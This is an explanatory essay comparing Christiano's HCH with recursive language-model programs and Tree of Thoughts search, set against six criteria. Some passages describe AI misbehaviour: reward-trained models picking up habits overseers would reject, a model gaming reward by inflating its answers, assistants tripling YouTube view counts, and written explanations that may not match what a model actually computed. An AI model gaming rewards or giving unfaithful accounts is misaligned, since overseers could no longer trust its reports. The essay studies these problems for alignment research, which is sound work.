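# Language-model programs that call themselves, as approximations of HCH

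## HCH and the idea of a model that asks itself questions

HCH is an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with the option of asking subquestions of exact copies of himself. Each copy may do the same, without end. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, proposed HCH in 2016 as a precise stand-in for the judgment a person would reach with far more thought than anyone has time for.

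Nobody can run HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of copies of one person. Programmers can run something similar using a language model, which is a program that continues text. A developer can start as many identical copies of a model as the budget allows. In a self-calling program, one run of the model can start further runs on subquestions and use their answers. Researchers have built such programs to write code, work through long documents and reason in steps. How closely any of them approximates HCH depends on details of HCH's definition.

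### The definition as a recursion

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

The circle is easier to handle one level at a time. Write H(Q) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q on his own, and H(Q, M) for the answer he gives when he may consult a machine M. Then:

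HCH₀(Q) = H(Q)

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

At level 1, Hugh consults copies of himself who work alone. At level 2, he consults copies who can each consult copies who work alone. HCH is the limit as the number of levels grows. In the limit, Hugh consults the same machine he helps to define, so HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH), which makes HCH a fixed point.

In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked whether the recursion ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will ask his machine too, and no one does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this happens only if Hugh uses the machine badly. A sensible Hugh splits a question only when he can't answer it himself. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas, A, B and C, would settle it, and ask for each separately. The copy working on A might want three smaller lemmas,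 and the copy who gets the first of those might simply prove it. Once every chain of subquestions ends like this, adding more levels doesn't change the answer.

Some chains don't end. Suppose Hugh decides to answer a certain question with the opposite of whatever the machine answers. If level 0 answers yes, level 1 answers no, level 2 answers yes, and the answers never converge. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier post by Christiano, avoids this problem by allowing random answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one self-consistent machine, which in this case would answer yes half the time. But there may be more than one. If Hugh forwards a question unchanged, any answer is consistent with the definition. Christiano considers a worse case, an answer that spreads like a virus by leading whoever reads it to give the same answer. When a commenter pressed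 him on this, Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique solution when subquestions can be circular, and said that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

HCH is also a family of procedures. Rafael Harth, another commenter, points out that it varies with the person and the time each copy gets. Each person's clock must stop while he waits for his copies, or the time allowed to the first Hugh would limit everyone below him.

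### A small example, with people

A family of four in Lyon wants to know the cheapest way to get to Madrid. Hugh receives the question and asks what it costs to drive, to take the train and to fly. Three copies of Hugh each get one of these questions. The driving copy splits its question into fuel, tolls and a night in a hotel, and three more copies answer €180, €110 and €140. The driving copy adds these up and reports €430. The train copy reports €150 and the plane copy €520.

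Each person working on one question is a node, and the node with the original question is the root. Decomposition is choosing the subquestions, and recombination is turning the answers a node gets back into its own answer. Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls below the root. Here it is 2, since the root calls three nodes and one of those calls three more, making seven nodes in all.

The first Hugh can make a mistake when he combines the answers. The train copy saw only the question "What does it cost to take the train from Lyon to Madrid?" and quoted the price of one seat, because he couldn't know that four people were travelling. If the first Hugh compares the three figures without checking what each one covers, he recommends the train. If he checks, he multiplies the train fare by four, gets €600, and tells the family to drive. The copies answered their own questions correctly,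 so the mistake, if Hugh makes it, comes from the wording of one subquestion and his failure to catch the problem. Context isolation makes this possible, because a node sees its own subquestion and whatever it writes or receives, but not the rest of the tree.

### Weak and strong HCH

The procedure in Christiano's 2016 post is now called weak HCH, as the later essay *Epistemology of HCH* points out. In weak HCH, only questions go down the tree and only answers come back up. Christiano later described a stronger version, in which nodes can also send each other messages and use a shared external memory. In the strong version, the train copy could have asked how many people were going, or Hugh could have asked the same copy a follow-up question instead of starting with a fresh one.

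Much of the extra strength comes from pointers. A pointer is a short label that stands for a larger piece of data, which a node can open or pass along unopened. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. Nobody could hand the whole list to the first person, but pointers let each person open only the few items he needs. Ought also describes pointers to other nodes, an idea it credits to strong HCH. These let a person resume an earlier conversation where it left off. Real people cannot be saved and restored, so Ought would hand the written record to someone new and accept losing whatever the first person had not written down.

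Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) analyzes mathematically how much the pointers matter in a simplified setting. It replaces Hugh with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Each copy advances a long computation by one step and asks the next copy to finish it. In weak HCH, a copy has to write the computation's entire memory into the subquestion, so the memory cannot outgrow what one copy can read. With pointers, a copy reads only the part of the memory where the next change happens. Hubinger showed this way that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he later extended the result to every problem solvable in exponential time. Strong HCH can solve every problem that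 any computer program can decide.

These statements describe what a perfectly trained model would do, but a reader objected in a comment on Hubinger's first post that no physical machine could be trained perfectly. If so, a safety argument that relies on perfect training doesn't cover the machines people can build.

Christiano's writing shows that weak HCH can branch, though forum readers have disagreed about this. Some thought it allowed only a single chain, in which each copy calls one other, as in a recursive factorial program, and that splitting a question several ways needed the strong version. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, the person judges whether White wins a game of chess by asking one subquestion for each of White's possible moves, using only plain questions and answers. Under the 2016 post, a commenter asked what a tree could do if each person had one day and ten queries,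 with ten levels in total. Christiano replied in terms of a "branching factor" of 10, and mentioned pointers separately, as a possible way to strengthen the model.

He guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The tree would have about 1.1 billion nodes, each a person working for one day, which adds up to some three million years of work. The commenter doubted that this would be enough, because a person can't become fluent in calculus in one day.

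### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

HCH is the target of iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training AI systems. The plan starts with a model that imitates Hugh working alone. In the amplification step, Hugh gets several copies of that model to consult, and together they form a team that is slower than the model but can answer harder questions. In the distillation step, developers train a new, fast model to give the answers that the team would give. Hugh then gets copies of the new model, and the two steps repeat. If every round of training copied the team perfectly, the model after n rounds would answer as HCHₙ does, and HCH is the limit as n grows. In the version that Ought sketched in a May 2018 talk, the tree behind the model doubles in size with every round. One trained network stands in for the whole tree, so developers never write out the tree or run HCH itself.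 *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes training by reward as well as by imitation, and random audits in which the stronger team examines how the new model reached its answers.

All of this assumes that people can break hard thinking into small pieces and put the results back together. Ought used the term factored cognition for the question of whether and how they can do this. In its set-up, each question gets a workspace where one person can reply, take notes or ask subquestions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. People see nothing of the other workspaces except the answers to their own subquestions, and a budget limits the size of the tree of questions. Each person might get only 15 minutes. The time limit is short because someone who works on a problem for a week builds up an understanding that they never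 write down, and Ought wanted every step written down so that a machine could later learn to imitate it.

Ought set out to test whether people working like this could match, on essentially all important tasks, a single person who works for a long time, and whether a large enough tree could beat every other systematic way of solving problems. It proposed testing the method on problems that seemed poorly suited to it. Some were puzzles that people give up on and then solve in the shower the next day. Others came from halfway through a mathematics textbook and relied on concepts the reader had built up by working through everything before.

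Ought argued that the tree could in principle carry out any algorithm, since simple steps passed from person to person can imitate a computer. A failure would therefore mean that people who each saw a small piece had not found the right algorithm. Ought's taxonomy also writes the scheme as a function f(x, n), which solves a task x with at most n calls to a person, and HCH is the case in which n has no bound. This n counts all the calls in the tree, while the n in HCHₙ counts levels. Ought also notes in the taxonomy that if the person at the root makes a bad mistake, the answer is wrong no matter how well everyone else did. Ought later wrote toolkits in which language models take the place of the people.

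### The same example, with a language model at each node

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next. It reads and writes text in short chunks called tokens, each often a word or part of one. To answer a question, it produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can read at one step, and text outside it has no effect on the next token. Models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning before the answer, in the same text. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

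A model by itself only writes text. The ordinary program around it, called the scaffold, gives it text and acts on what it writes. The scaffold can look things up for the model or run code for it, often in a REPL (short for "read-eval-print loop"), a programming session that executes code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces.

When a model gets the family's question instead, the scaffold puts the question in the model's context window, along with a note on how to request help. The root run reasons for a few lines and writes three subquestions. The scaffold recognises these as requests and starts three new runs of the same model, each with one subquestion in its window. The run on driving requests three more. The scaffold pastes each answer, as text, into the window of the run that requested it. The root run receives prices of €430, €150 and €520, and it has to notice, as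 Hugh did, that one of them is for a single seat.

If the scaffold offers a REPL, the root can do the same thing in code. It writes a loop over "car", "train" and "plane" that calls a model each time and stores the results in variables. The code can then multiply and compare the results without the root having to copy any figures. Recursive language models, a 2025 design, work similarly and also keep the user's whole prompt in a variable.

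The tree still has seven nodes and a recursion depth of 2, but some things that were impossible for Hugh are now easy. The copies are identical, and the root can wait an hour without using up its allotted time, although the model at each node isn't Hugh.

### What a resemblance would be worth

Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", not as an efficient way to answer hard questions. He called it the best way he knew, but was cautious even about that. An earlier wording of the post, preserved on Arbital as *Humans consulting HCH*, describes it as "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals. His reasons for hope depend on the abilities of the person at each node of the tree. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he grants that a four-year-old with access to his own considered judgment would have nothing useful to say about political economy. He thinks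 an adult with a few days to spend is probably different, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it.

Christiano defined versions of HCH that a machine could run. One of them, HCHᴾ, uses a prediction algorithm P to predict what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He wrote that HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P and probably won't match it. He left open whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgment. The system is safer but less capable when the person being predicted is more guarded.

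*Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes the question of whether HCH captures what we mean by good judgment from the question of how well a program can approximate HCH. Progress on the second does not help answer the first. A self-calling program can also reproduce HCH's tree of calls without reproducing the person's judgment at each node. If the model at each node answered as a careful person would with the same help, the program would be a finite piece of HCHᴾ, and whatever is right in Christiano's case for HCH would have some bearing on it. But a model that had learned to produce high-scoring answers by any means could ask the same three questions about trains and planes and combine the answers just as well, and that would not show whose judgment the family was getting.

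## What a program must share with HCH to count as an approximation

Six criteria follow from the definition HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH). Four concern how the calls fit together, and a programmer can check them by reading the scaffold's code. Christiano's case for HCH depends on the other two, which concern where the answerer at each node got its way of answering and whether its answers settle as the tree gets deeper.

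Several of the examples below come from *Recursive Language Models* (2025) by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, who designed the recursive language model. The paper's main text does not mention HCH. The nearest link is its citation of a 2021 paper on summarising books, which Christiano co-wrote, but only as a method for one kind of task. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of recursive language models and HCH, so any comparison has to rest on how the programs work.

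### 1. Every node runs the same answerer

The same H appears at every level of the recursion. HCH should give Hugh's own judgment after a great deal of thought, which it can do only because everyone he consults is also Hugh. If he consulted his neighbour, the answer would mix two people's judgment. Hugh also has some idea of how far to trust a copy of himself, since he knows what he is good at.

*DAR* (2026), a study of how well models reason about rules, includes a recursive language model that meets this criterion, because the same model writes the code as the "supervisor" and answers the sub-calls as the "worker". In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls to balance quality against cost. That program fails the criterion, since the subanswers come from a weaker model than the one that relies on them.

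A closer match to HCH doesn't guarantee better answers. In *DAR*, GPT-5.1's accuracy on one task fell from 0.863 with a single direct prompt to 0.125 with the supervisor and workers.

### 2. A node sees only its question and its subanswers

H(Q, M) has two inputs, a question and a machine to consult. If a node could also read the rest of the tree, its answer to Q would depend on where in the tree Q came up, so HCH would no longer have a single answer to Q. This argument applies to weak HCH, and a program whose nodes share files is better compared with strong HCH.

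*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proposed a model that meets this criterion, and a follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes the mechanism in detail. When the model reaches a subproblem, it writes a marker that opens a call. The scaffold then starts a new text containing only the subproblem, and the same model continues from there. When that run finishes, the scaffold copies only its answer into the parent's text. Calls can be nested. Each new text goes on top of a stack, and the model reads only the top one.

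Their example is add(square(double(2)), 1), in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. The run on double(2) receives only that expression and returns 4. The run above it squares 4 and returns 6, the last digit of 16. The root run adds 1 and returns 7.

An ordinary chain of thought fails the criterion because the model does the same steps in one text and can read all of it at every point. Yang and colleagues explain why this matters in practice. Suppose the value of some inner step equals the final answer in every training example. A model with the full text in its context can learn to copy that value instead of working out the answer. They prove that a model can score perfectly on new examples of the same kind and still fail when given the subproblem alone. They also show that a chain-of-thought model needs only a modestly larger network to learn to ignore the irrelevant text. But if training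 favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, and copying is simpler, the model learns to copy. An isolated run can't learn this shortcut because the value isn't in its context.

The criterion limits what the scaffold shows a node, but not how much the parent can write in the subquestion. In the comments under Christiano's post, Vaniver suggests that Hugh could send each copy the whole chain of questions that led to its own. A copy could then notice a loop, such as A depending on B, B on C, and C on A. This still fits the definition, because the chain is part of the question.

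### 3. The node chooses its own subquestions

Hugh uses his own judgment to decide what to ask. If a developer writes the subquestions in advance, the tree reflects the developer's idea of the problem, even if the model answers each one well.

Recursive language models meet this criterion. At first, the root model sees only some facts about the prompt, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to look through the text, split it and ask questions about the pieces. Zhang and colleagues list earlier systems that also let the model decide when to call a model, including ViperGPT, THREAD and ReDel.

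The compaction agent used for comparison does not count as an approximation of HCH because its model never decides what to ask about the documents. The agent feeds documents to the model until the context window is full, has the model summarise what it has read, and continues from the summary. If a single document is too long for the window, the scaffold cuts it into chunks.

Advice from a developer is harder to classify. The instructions for GPT-5 included worked examples, one of which shows how to cut a text into ten pieces and ask the same question about each. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed an extra warning because it otherwise launched thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks. Hugh also learned from other people how to break up a problem, so advice alone doesn't make a program less like HCH. But the more closely a model follows the examples in its instructions,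 the more the developer, rather than the model, decides how to break up the problem.

### 4. The subanswers come from the same process

A program can use the same model everywhere and still fail this criterion, which concerns what each copy can do. If Hugh's copies had to work alone, he couldn't answer any question that needed more than one round of splitting.

The recursive model of Yang and colleagues meets the criterion, since any run can open further calls. The default version of Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model does not. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce their results, points out that sub-calls at the default depth of 1 go to a standard model without its own REPL. Zhang and colleagues also built a deeper version that meets the criterion. Its root can call a function that starts another full recursive run, with its own REPL and sub-calls. At the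 depth limit, this function falls back to a plain call.

A program can still approximate HCH if calls at its depth limit have to work alone, because the bottom level of any finite tree does too, including that of HCHₙ for finite n. A useful test is to raise the depth limit by one and see whether anything changes besides the size of the tree. In a recursive language model, going from depth 1 to depth 2 gives the sub-calls a REPL and new instructions, which makes them a different kind of node, while going from depth 2 to depth 3 only adds a level.

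### 5. The answerer imitates a person

Hugh's machine answers by "perfectly imitating" him. Christiano hopes that a tree of Hughs will want what Hugh wants, because each node answers as he would. Developers can also train a model by rewarding good results, however it gets them. Such a model picks up whatever habits raise its score, which may include some that Hugh would reject if he saw them.

Christiano's HCHᴾ meets the criterion by definition, to the extent that the algorithm P predicts people accurately. A tree of real people, as in Ought's set-up, meets it without any prediction. Among language models, the nearest match is one that has only learned to predict human writing, although it imitates many writers, none of whom is Hugh. Companies then train their reasoning models, including GPT-5, partly by rewarding correct answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this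 way inside the recursive scaffold, on a task that a program can mark, and the resulting model fails the criterion.

Training a model to imitate something other than a person is also not enough. The same team trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce transcripts of Qwen3-Coder working as a recursive language model. They collected 2,250 transcripts and threw out those that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072. So the small model learned to imitate a larger model, from transcripts selected partly by score. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a model from scratch on records of an exact search through positions in the board game Go, so it learned to imitate an algorithm.

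Christiano's variants loosen the criterion. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A is trained to find the output that a person would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. The reward is that person's rating. Christiano guessed that this version, unlike HCHᴾ, could probably match the abilities of the underlying algorithm.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes imitation mainly as a way to get each new model started. It attributes most of the safety of iterated amplification to training on the overseers' approval, including their approval of how the model reached its answers. It also advises readers to picture a "corrigible" assistant inside HCH's boxes instead of a human. Such an assistant stays cautious about whether it is really helping and checks with its overseers when unsure.

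On this looser reading, the answerer either imitates a person or has learned from a person's careful approval of how it works. Training it on an automatic score for correct answers meets neither condition.

### 6. The answer approaches a limit as depth grows

HCH is the limit of HCHₙ, so if a program's answer keeps changing as its tree gets deeper, there is no ideal answer for the shallow version to approximate. The arithmetic example meets this criterion because the run on double(2) makes no further calls, so the program returns 7 whether its depth limit is 2 or 200. In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway describes a general rule that would ensure this. Hugh must only ask questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, in a sense that rules out an endless series of smaller and smaller questions.

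Tests of deeper recursive language models have given mixed results. OOLONG is a benchmark in which the answer depends on almost every line of a long text. With Qwen3-Coder at every node, the OOLONG score fell from 48 percent at depth 1 to 26 percent at depth 2, then rose to 32 percent at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors. At greater depths the sub-calls also write code and add their own errors. With GPT-5 at the root, the scores at the three depths were 56, 56.5 and 58 percent, which looks closer to convergence. But the average can stay level while individual answers change, so a proper test would compare the answers to each question at each depth. *Think, But Don't Overthink*, which used DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant sub-calls, which led to badly formatted output and much longer running times.

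A limit can also be bad, such as an answer that spreads like a virus. A commenter called cousin_it imagined an HCH that is sure that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof, and asked whether a program that approximates HCH without simulating many people would reach the right solution.

If a model is trained to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model, training could settle on any set of answers that agree with each other, because every answer depends on the model's other answers. A tree with a depth limit is less exposed to this risk because the nodes at the bottom work alone, so their answers don't depend on the rest of the tree.

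### Why the shape of the tree says nothing about the answerer

Replacing Hugh with any function f that takes a question and a machine to consult gives Fₙ(Q) = f(Q, Fₙ₋₁). Every node runs f, sees only its own question and subanswers, chooses what to ask, and gets its subanswers from the same process. The four structural criteria hold for any f, because none of them depends on how f was produced or what it tends to answer.

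Suppose developers reward a model for giving large numbers. The model learns to pass every question on unchanged and add 1 to the answer it gets back. If a copy with nobody to consult answers 0, then F₁ answers 1, F₂ answers 2, and Fₙ answers n. The program meets all the structural criteria, but it fails the other two because no sensible person would answer like this and the answers grow without limit as n increases.

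The Go model is a less artificial case. It also has HCH's structure, and its answers should settle, since every line of play ends. It still isn't a person, but for Go this hardly matters. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* notes that HCH could play the game by searching through all possible moves, so a tree of Hughs would do much the same thing as the model. The rules determine which moves win, and any node that follows them correctly will agree with Hugh. If the family in Lyon asked whether the trip is worth the money, no rules would determine the answer. It would depend on how the nodes weigh a holiday against savings, and a model could weigh them very differently from Hugh.

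Hubinger's proofs about what HCH can compute also replace Hugh with an idealised algorithm. His results therefore apply to trees of models that work the way that algorithm does, and they cover only which problems such a tree could solve.

### Is the structure useful without the person?

One can argue that a program that calls itself counts as an approximation of HCH because people can inspect its steps. Each call leaves a question and an answer in ordinary text. Because the calls are isolated, an auditor can check one answer without reading the rest of the tree, or rerun the question to see whether the answer changes. If the copy asked about the train quoted the price of a single seat, the auditor can see the mistake in one short exchange. In a long chain of thought, the auditor might have to read everything to find it. None of this depends on how the model was trained.

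The benefit has limits. A tree with thousands of calls is too large for one person to read, so an auditor would need to sample it or get help from other models. The auditor also can't inspect the computation within each call, and the written explanation may not match it. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* concedes that nothing guarantees a match but argues that honest explanations are probably the easiest way for a model to pass frequent, thorough audits.

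Individually sound answers can also combine into a bad result, as in an example from the FAQ. Someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of assistants proposes getting more views. Another group, which never saw the revenue goal, then raises the number of views by counting each one three times. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the subquestion with the original goal. Context isolation makes each answer easier to check but also makes this kind of mistake more likely.

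Others could object that calling such a program an approximation of HCH is misleading, because the name could lead people to trust the program for reasons that apply only to Hugh. Christiano hoped that the versions a machine could run would be aligned with a person's enlightened judgment, at least when the human was "suitably prudent and wise". If a careless person at the nodes would weaken the argument for that hope, a model that no one trained to answer like a person would weaken it more.

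Christiano's later views, as the FAQ reports them, partly answer this objection. If the boxes can contain an assistant, a program doesn't fail just because its nodes aren't human. The FAQ also describes the models that iterated amplification produces as having "no HCH-like constraints on their cognition". But the assistant that replaces the human has to be corrigible, and the FAQ calls finding a precise definition of corrigibility an open problem. So a narrower objection remains. A node doesn't have to be a person, but there has to be some reason to trust it, and the structure of the calls doesn't provide one.

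I think both sides can be right, because people use HCH for different purposes. The structure is enough for someone studying what a tree of limited reasoners can compute, and it is also useful to someone who wants mistakes to be easier to find. Someone who wants to know what Hugh would conclude after long thought also needs evidence about the nodes.

### Six systems compared

The table applies the criteria to five systems that researchers have built and to HCHᴾ, which Christiano defined but did not build. "Untested" means the study did not report results at several depths.

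| System | 1. Same answerer | 2. Isolated nodes | 3. Chooses subquestions | 4. Same process | 5. Imitates a person | 6. Approaches a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5 root, GPT-5-mini sub-calls, depth 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mixed results in deeper versions |
| Deeper recursive language model from the same team: Qwen3-Coder at every node, depth 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of it on OOLONG |
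| Supervisor and workers in *DAR*: one model in both roles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Untested |
| Go model of Yang, Srebro and Li: trained on records of exact search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, imitates an algorithm | Expected, since games end |
| Compaction agent: GPT-5-nano summarises, GPT-5 answers | No | Partly, since summaries carry over | No | No | No | Does not apply |
| HCHᴾ: an algorithm predicts a person who can consult HCHᴾ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if P predicts well | Not guaranteed |

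## Searching over lines of reasoning is a different kind of tree

Some programs call a language model many times and arrange the calls in a tree without splitting the question into subquestions. They start several attempts at the same question, drop the ones that look bad and continue the rest. Computer scientists call this a search tree. When drawn, it looks much like an HCH tree, and some papers use the same words for both, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

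### How Tree of Thoughts works

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. One of its tests was Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

A "thought" is one step of reasoning, which in this puzzle is one equation. The program works as follows:

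1. The scaffold shows the model the four numbers and asks for possible next steps. The model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. For each proposal, the scaffold asks the model whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold asks three times, since a single answer may be wrong.
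3. The scaffold keeps the five proposals with the best scores and discards the others.
4. It repeats the process from each survivor. From 4, 4 and 10, the model can propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

This version carries five lines of reasoning forward at once, so it never goes back. The version for small crosswords backtracks. It fills in the most promising word, then the next, until the model judges that some remaining clue has become impossible. Then it returns to the previous state and tries another word.

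The team ran GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023. It solved 4 percent with an ordinary chain of thought and 74 percent with Tree of Thoughts, or 45 percent if the scaffold kept only one proposal at each step. About 60 percent of the chains of thought could no longer reach 24 after their first equation.

Part of the gain came from having more tries. Chain of thought's score rose to 49 percent when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 100 separate attempts got it right. Those attempts took about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle, compared with 5,500 for Tree of Thoughts. So with a similar number of tokens, choosing which attempts to continue worked better than making more independent attempts.

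Proposing good steps was harder than judging them. The program solved 64 percent of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, but only 31 percent when the models swapped roles.

### Game of 24 since 2023

The scaffold still makes a large difference for models not specially trained in long reasoning. In *MDToC* (2025), GPT-4o solved 9 percent of puzzles with a chain of thought and 88 percent with Tree of Thoughts. Researchers also still use the puzzle to compare search methods, and a method from *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reached 81 percent.

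Reasoning models have made the scaffold less necessary. Their developers train them to write long chains of thought, in which they can drop a failed step and try another, so the search happens inside one text. In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested three such models on 25 puzzles and then 25 harder ones, without letting them run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76 percent of the easier set and 65 percent of the harder one. OpenAI's o3 solved 54 and 22 percent, and DeepSeek R1 47 and 32 percent. These scores aren't comparable with the 74 percent from 2023, because the puzzles were different.

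This internal search can go wrong too. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), the most common mistake was to conclude that a puzzle had no solution, although every puzzle had one. Some models kept reasoning until they crashed or stopped without solving the puzzle.

Newer models probably do better than these. A short program can easily solve the puzzle by checking at most 3,888 sequences, because there are 36 possible first steps (six pairs of numbers, with six results each), then 18 second steps and 6 last ones. Game of 24 is now mainly useful as a small example of search.

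### One success or all of them

Search researchers distinguish two kinds of branching. *Mixtures of Deterministic-Probabilistic Networks and their AND/OR Search Space* (2012) defines OR states as alternative ways of solving a problem and AND states as subproblems that all need solving. In a tree with only OR branching, a solution is a single path from the root to a leaf. In a tree that also has AND states, a solution is a smaller tree, because it has to include every branch below each AND state it contains.

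Tree of Thoughts uses OR branching. In the Game of 24, for example, each branch is an attempt to make 24 from the same four numbers, and the program needs only one to succeed. An HCH tree typically uses AND branching. A copy of Hugh working out the cost of driving to Madrid needs all three of the fuel, toll and hotel costs to get the total.

Decomposition can also solve the puzzle. The root factors 24 into 6 × 4, then calls one node to make 6 from 10 and 4 and another to make 4 from 13 and 9. The nodes return 10 − 4 and 13 − 9, and the root multiplies them. Neither node's prompt needs to include the target, 24.

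The hardest part of this puzzle was finding the right split, and the root had to do that itself. Suppose it had noticed that 24 is also 3 × 8, and had asked one node to make 3 from 13 and 10 and another to make 8 from 9 and 4. The first node correctly returns 13 − 10. The second fails, since 9 and 4 can make 13, 5, 36 or 2.25 but not 8. The root can't use the first node's answer and must try another split. Trying out splits is a search, and the pieces are so easy to solve that the puzzle is a good test of search but a poor test of decomposition.

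Search needs a way to score unfinished attempts so that the program can choose which to continue. The steps along the successful path are the solution, so there is nothing to recombine. Decomposition doesn't need scores, but the root has to combine the answers correctly. If the root let both nodes use any of the four numbers, one could return 10 − 4 for the 6 and the other could return the 4 itself, so the combined answer would use the 4 twice even though each part was correct.

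### What a wrong branch costs

Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If a search makes k attempts and can recognise a correct one, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In a decomposition, a node that needs k correct subanswers gets them all with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and k = 3, the search succeeds 99 percent of the time, while the node gets all its subanswers right 51 percent of the time. A wrong attempt in a search wastes calls, but a wrong subanswer can make every answer above it wrong unless the parent notices.

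The advantage depends on recognising a correct attempt. A program can check the arithmetic in Game of 24, but nothing can check whether the family's trip is worth the money, so a search there would rely on the model's own judgment of its attempts. Yao and colleagues faced this problem in a creative writing task, where they had GPT-4 write five plans and vote for the best, then write five passages and vote again. In a blind comparison, members of the team preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage for 41 of 100 tasks and the chain-of-thought passage for 21.

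Search can also fail when the scoring is wrong. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When the program no longer discarded states that the model judged impossible, it found full solutions to three crosswords that the normal version couldn't solve within its limit of 100 steps. But the share of correct words in its answers fell from 60 to 41.5 percent, so discarding states helped overall. Removing backtracking instead lowered the share to 20 percent.

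Decomposition can reduce search when parts of a problem don't affect each other. If two independent parts have ten possible settings each, a plain search may have to try 100 combinations, while a program that solves them separately tries 20. *Decomposition During Search for Propagation-Based Constraint Solvers* (2007) gives a small example in which plain search solves the same part of a puzzle again for each way of solving the rest. Plain search makes five choices there, while a solver that detects the independent parts makes two choices and splits the problem once.

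### Programs that split the question and also retry

Many programs use both kinds of branching. *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning* (2020) plans a route by picking a point on the way and planning each half. If the family drives from Lyon to Madrid, they could stop in Barcelona or Toulouse, and either will do (OR). If they choose Barcelona, they need a route from Lyon to Barcelona and another from Barcelona to Madrid (AND).

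*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) applies the idea to tasks on websites. In one example, an agent must both select a recipe and note it down. It ranks two recipes, scored 1.0 and 0.95, and clicks on the first. That recipe meets the goal, so the agent never tries the second. ADaPT, an agent from 2024, instead splits a task only after a direct attempt has failed.

The same problem can often be written as either an AND-OR tree or an OR tree. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) provides an example from formal mathematics, where a tactic is a command that turns a goal into simpler goals. In the AND-OR tree it describes, the branches below a goal are alternative tactics, and the branches below a tactic are the goals it leaves, all of which need proofs. In the OR tree, each node holds the whole list of unfinished goals, and the branches are the possible next tactics. The paper's prover uses the OR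 tree for short bursts of trial and error and a structure like the AND-OR tree to organise the whole proof.

HCH allows both AND and OR branching. Hugh can combine his subanswers however he likes, and in Christiano's chess example he needs only one winning move for White. In a comment under Christiano's post, Vaniver suggests a way to retry, in which a stuck copy replies that it made no progress and the copy above then asks for different lemmas. So AND branching is typical of HCH trees, but the definition doesn't require it. Each call must still answer a question from the node above, whatever happens elsewhere in the tree.

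Tree of Thoughts doesn't meet this requirement. No run of the model generates questions for other runs, because the scaffold sends the same requests at every step. The method also ranks proposals from different branches against each other, so whether a line of reasoning continues depends on the quality of the competing ones.

Yang and colleagues describe a program in which a prover tries to prove a goal several times, each time from a different random seed. A verifier marks each attempt as correct, wrong or incomplete. If an attempt is incomplete, the verifier lists the remaining subgoals, and the program starts a new prover on each. The goal is proved if any attempt succeeds, and an incomplete attempt succeeds only if all of its subgoals are proved. Every call to the prover takes a goal and returns "correct" or "wrong", which is a question and an answer in HCH's sense, although the prover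 and verifier may be different models.

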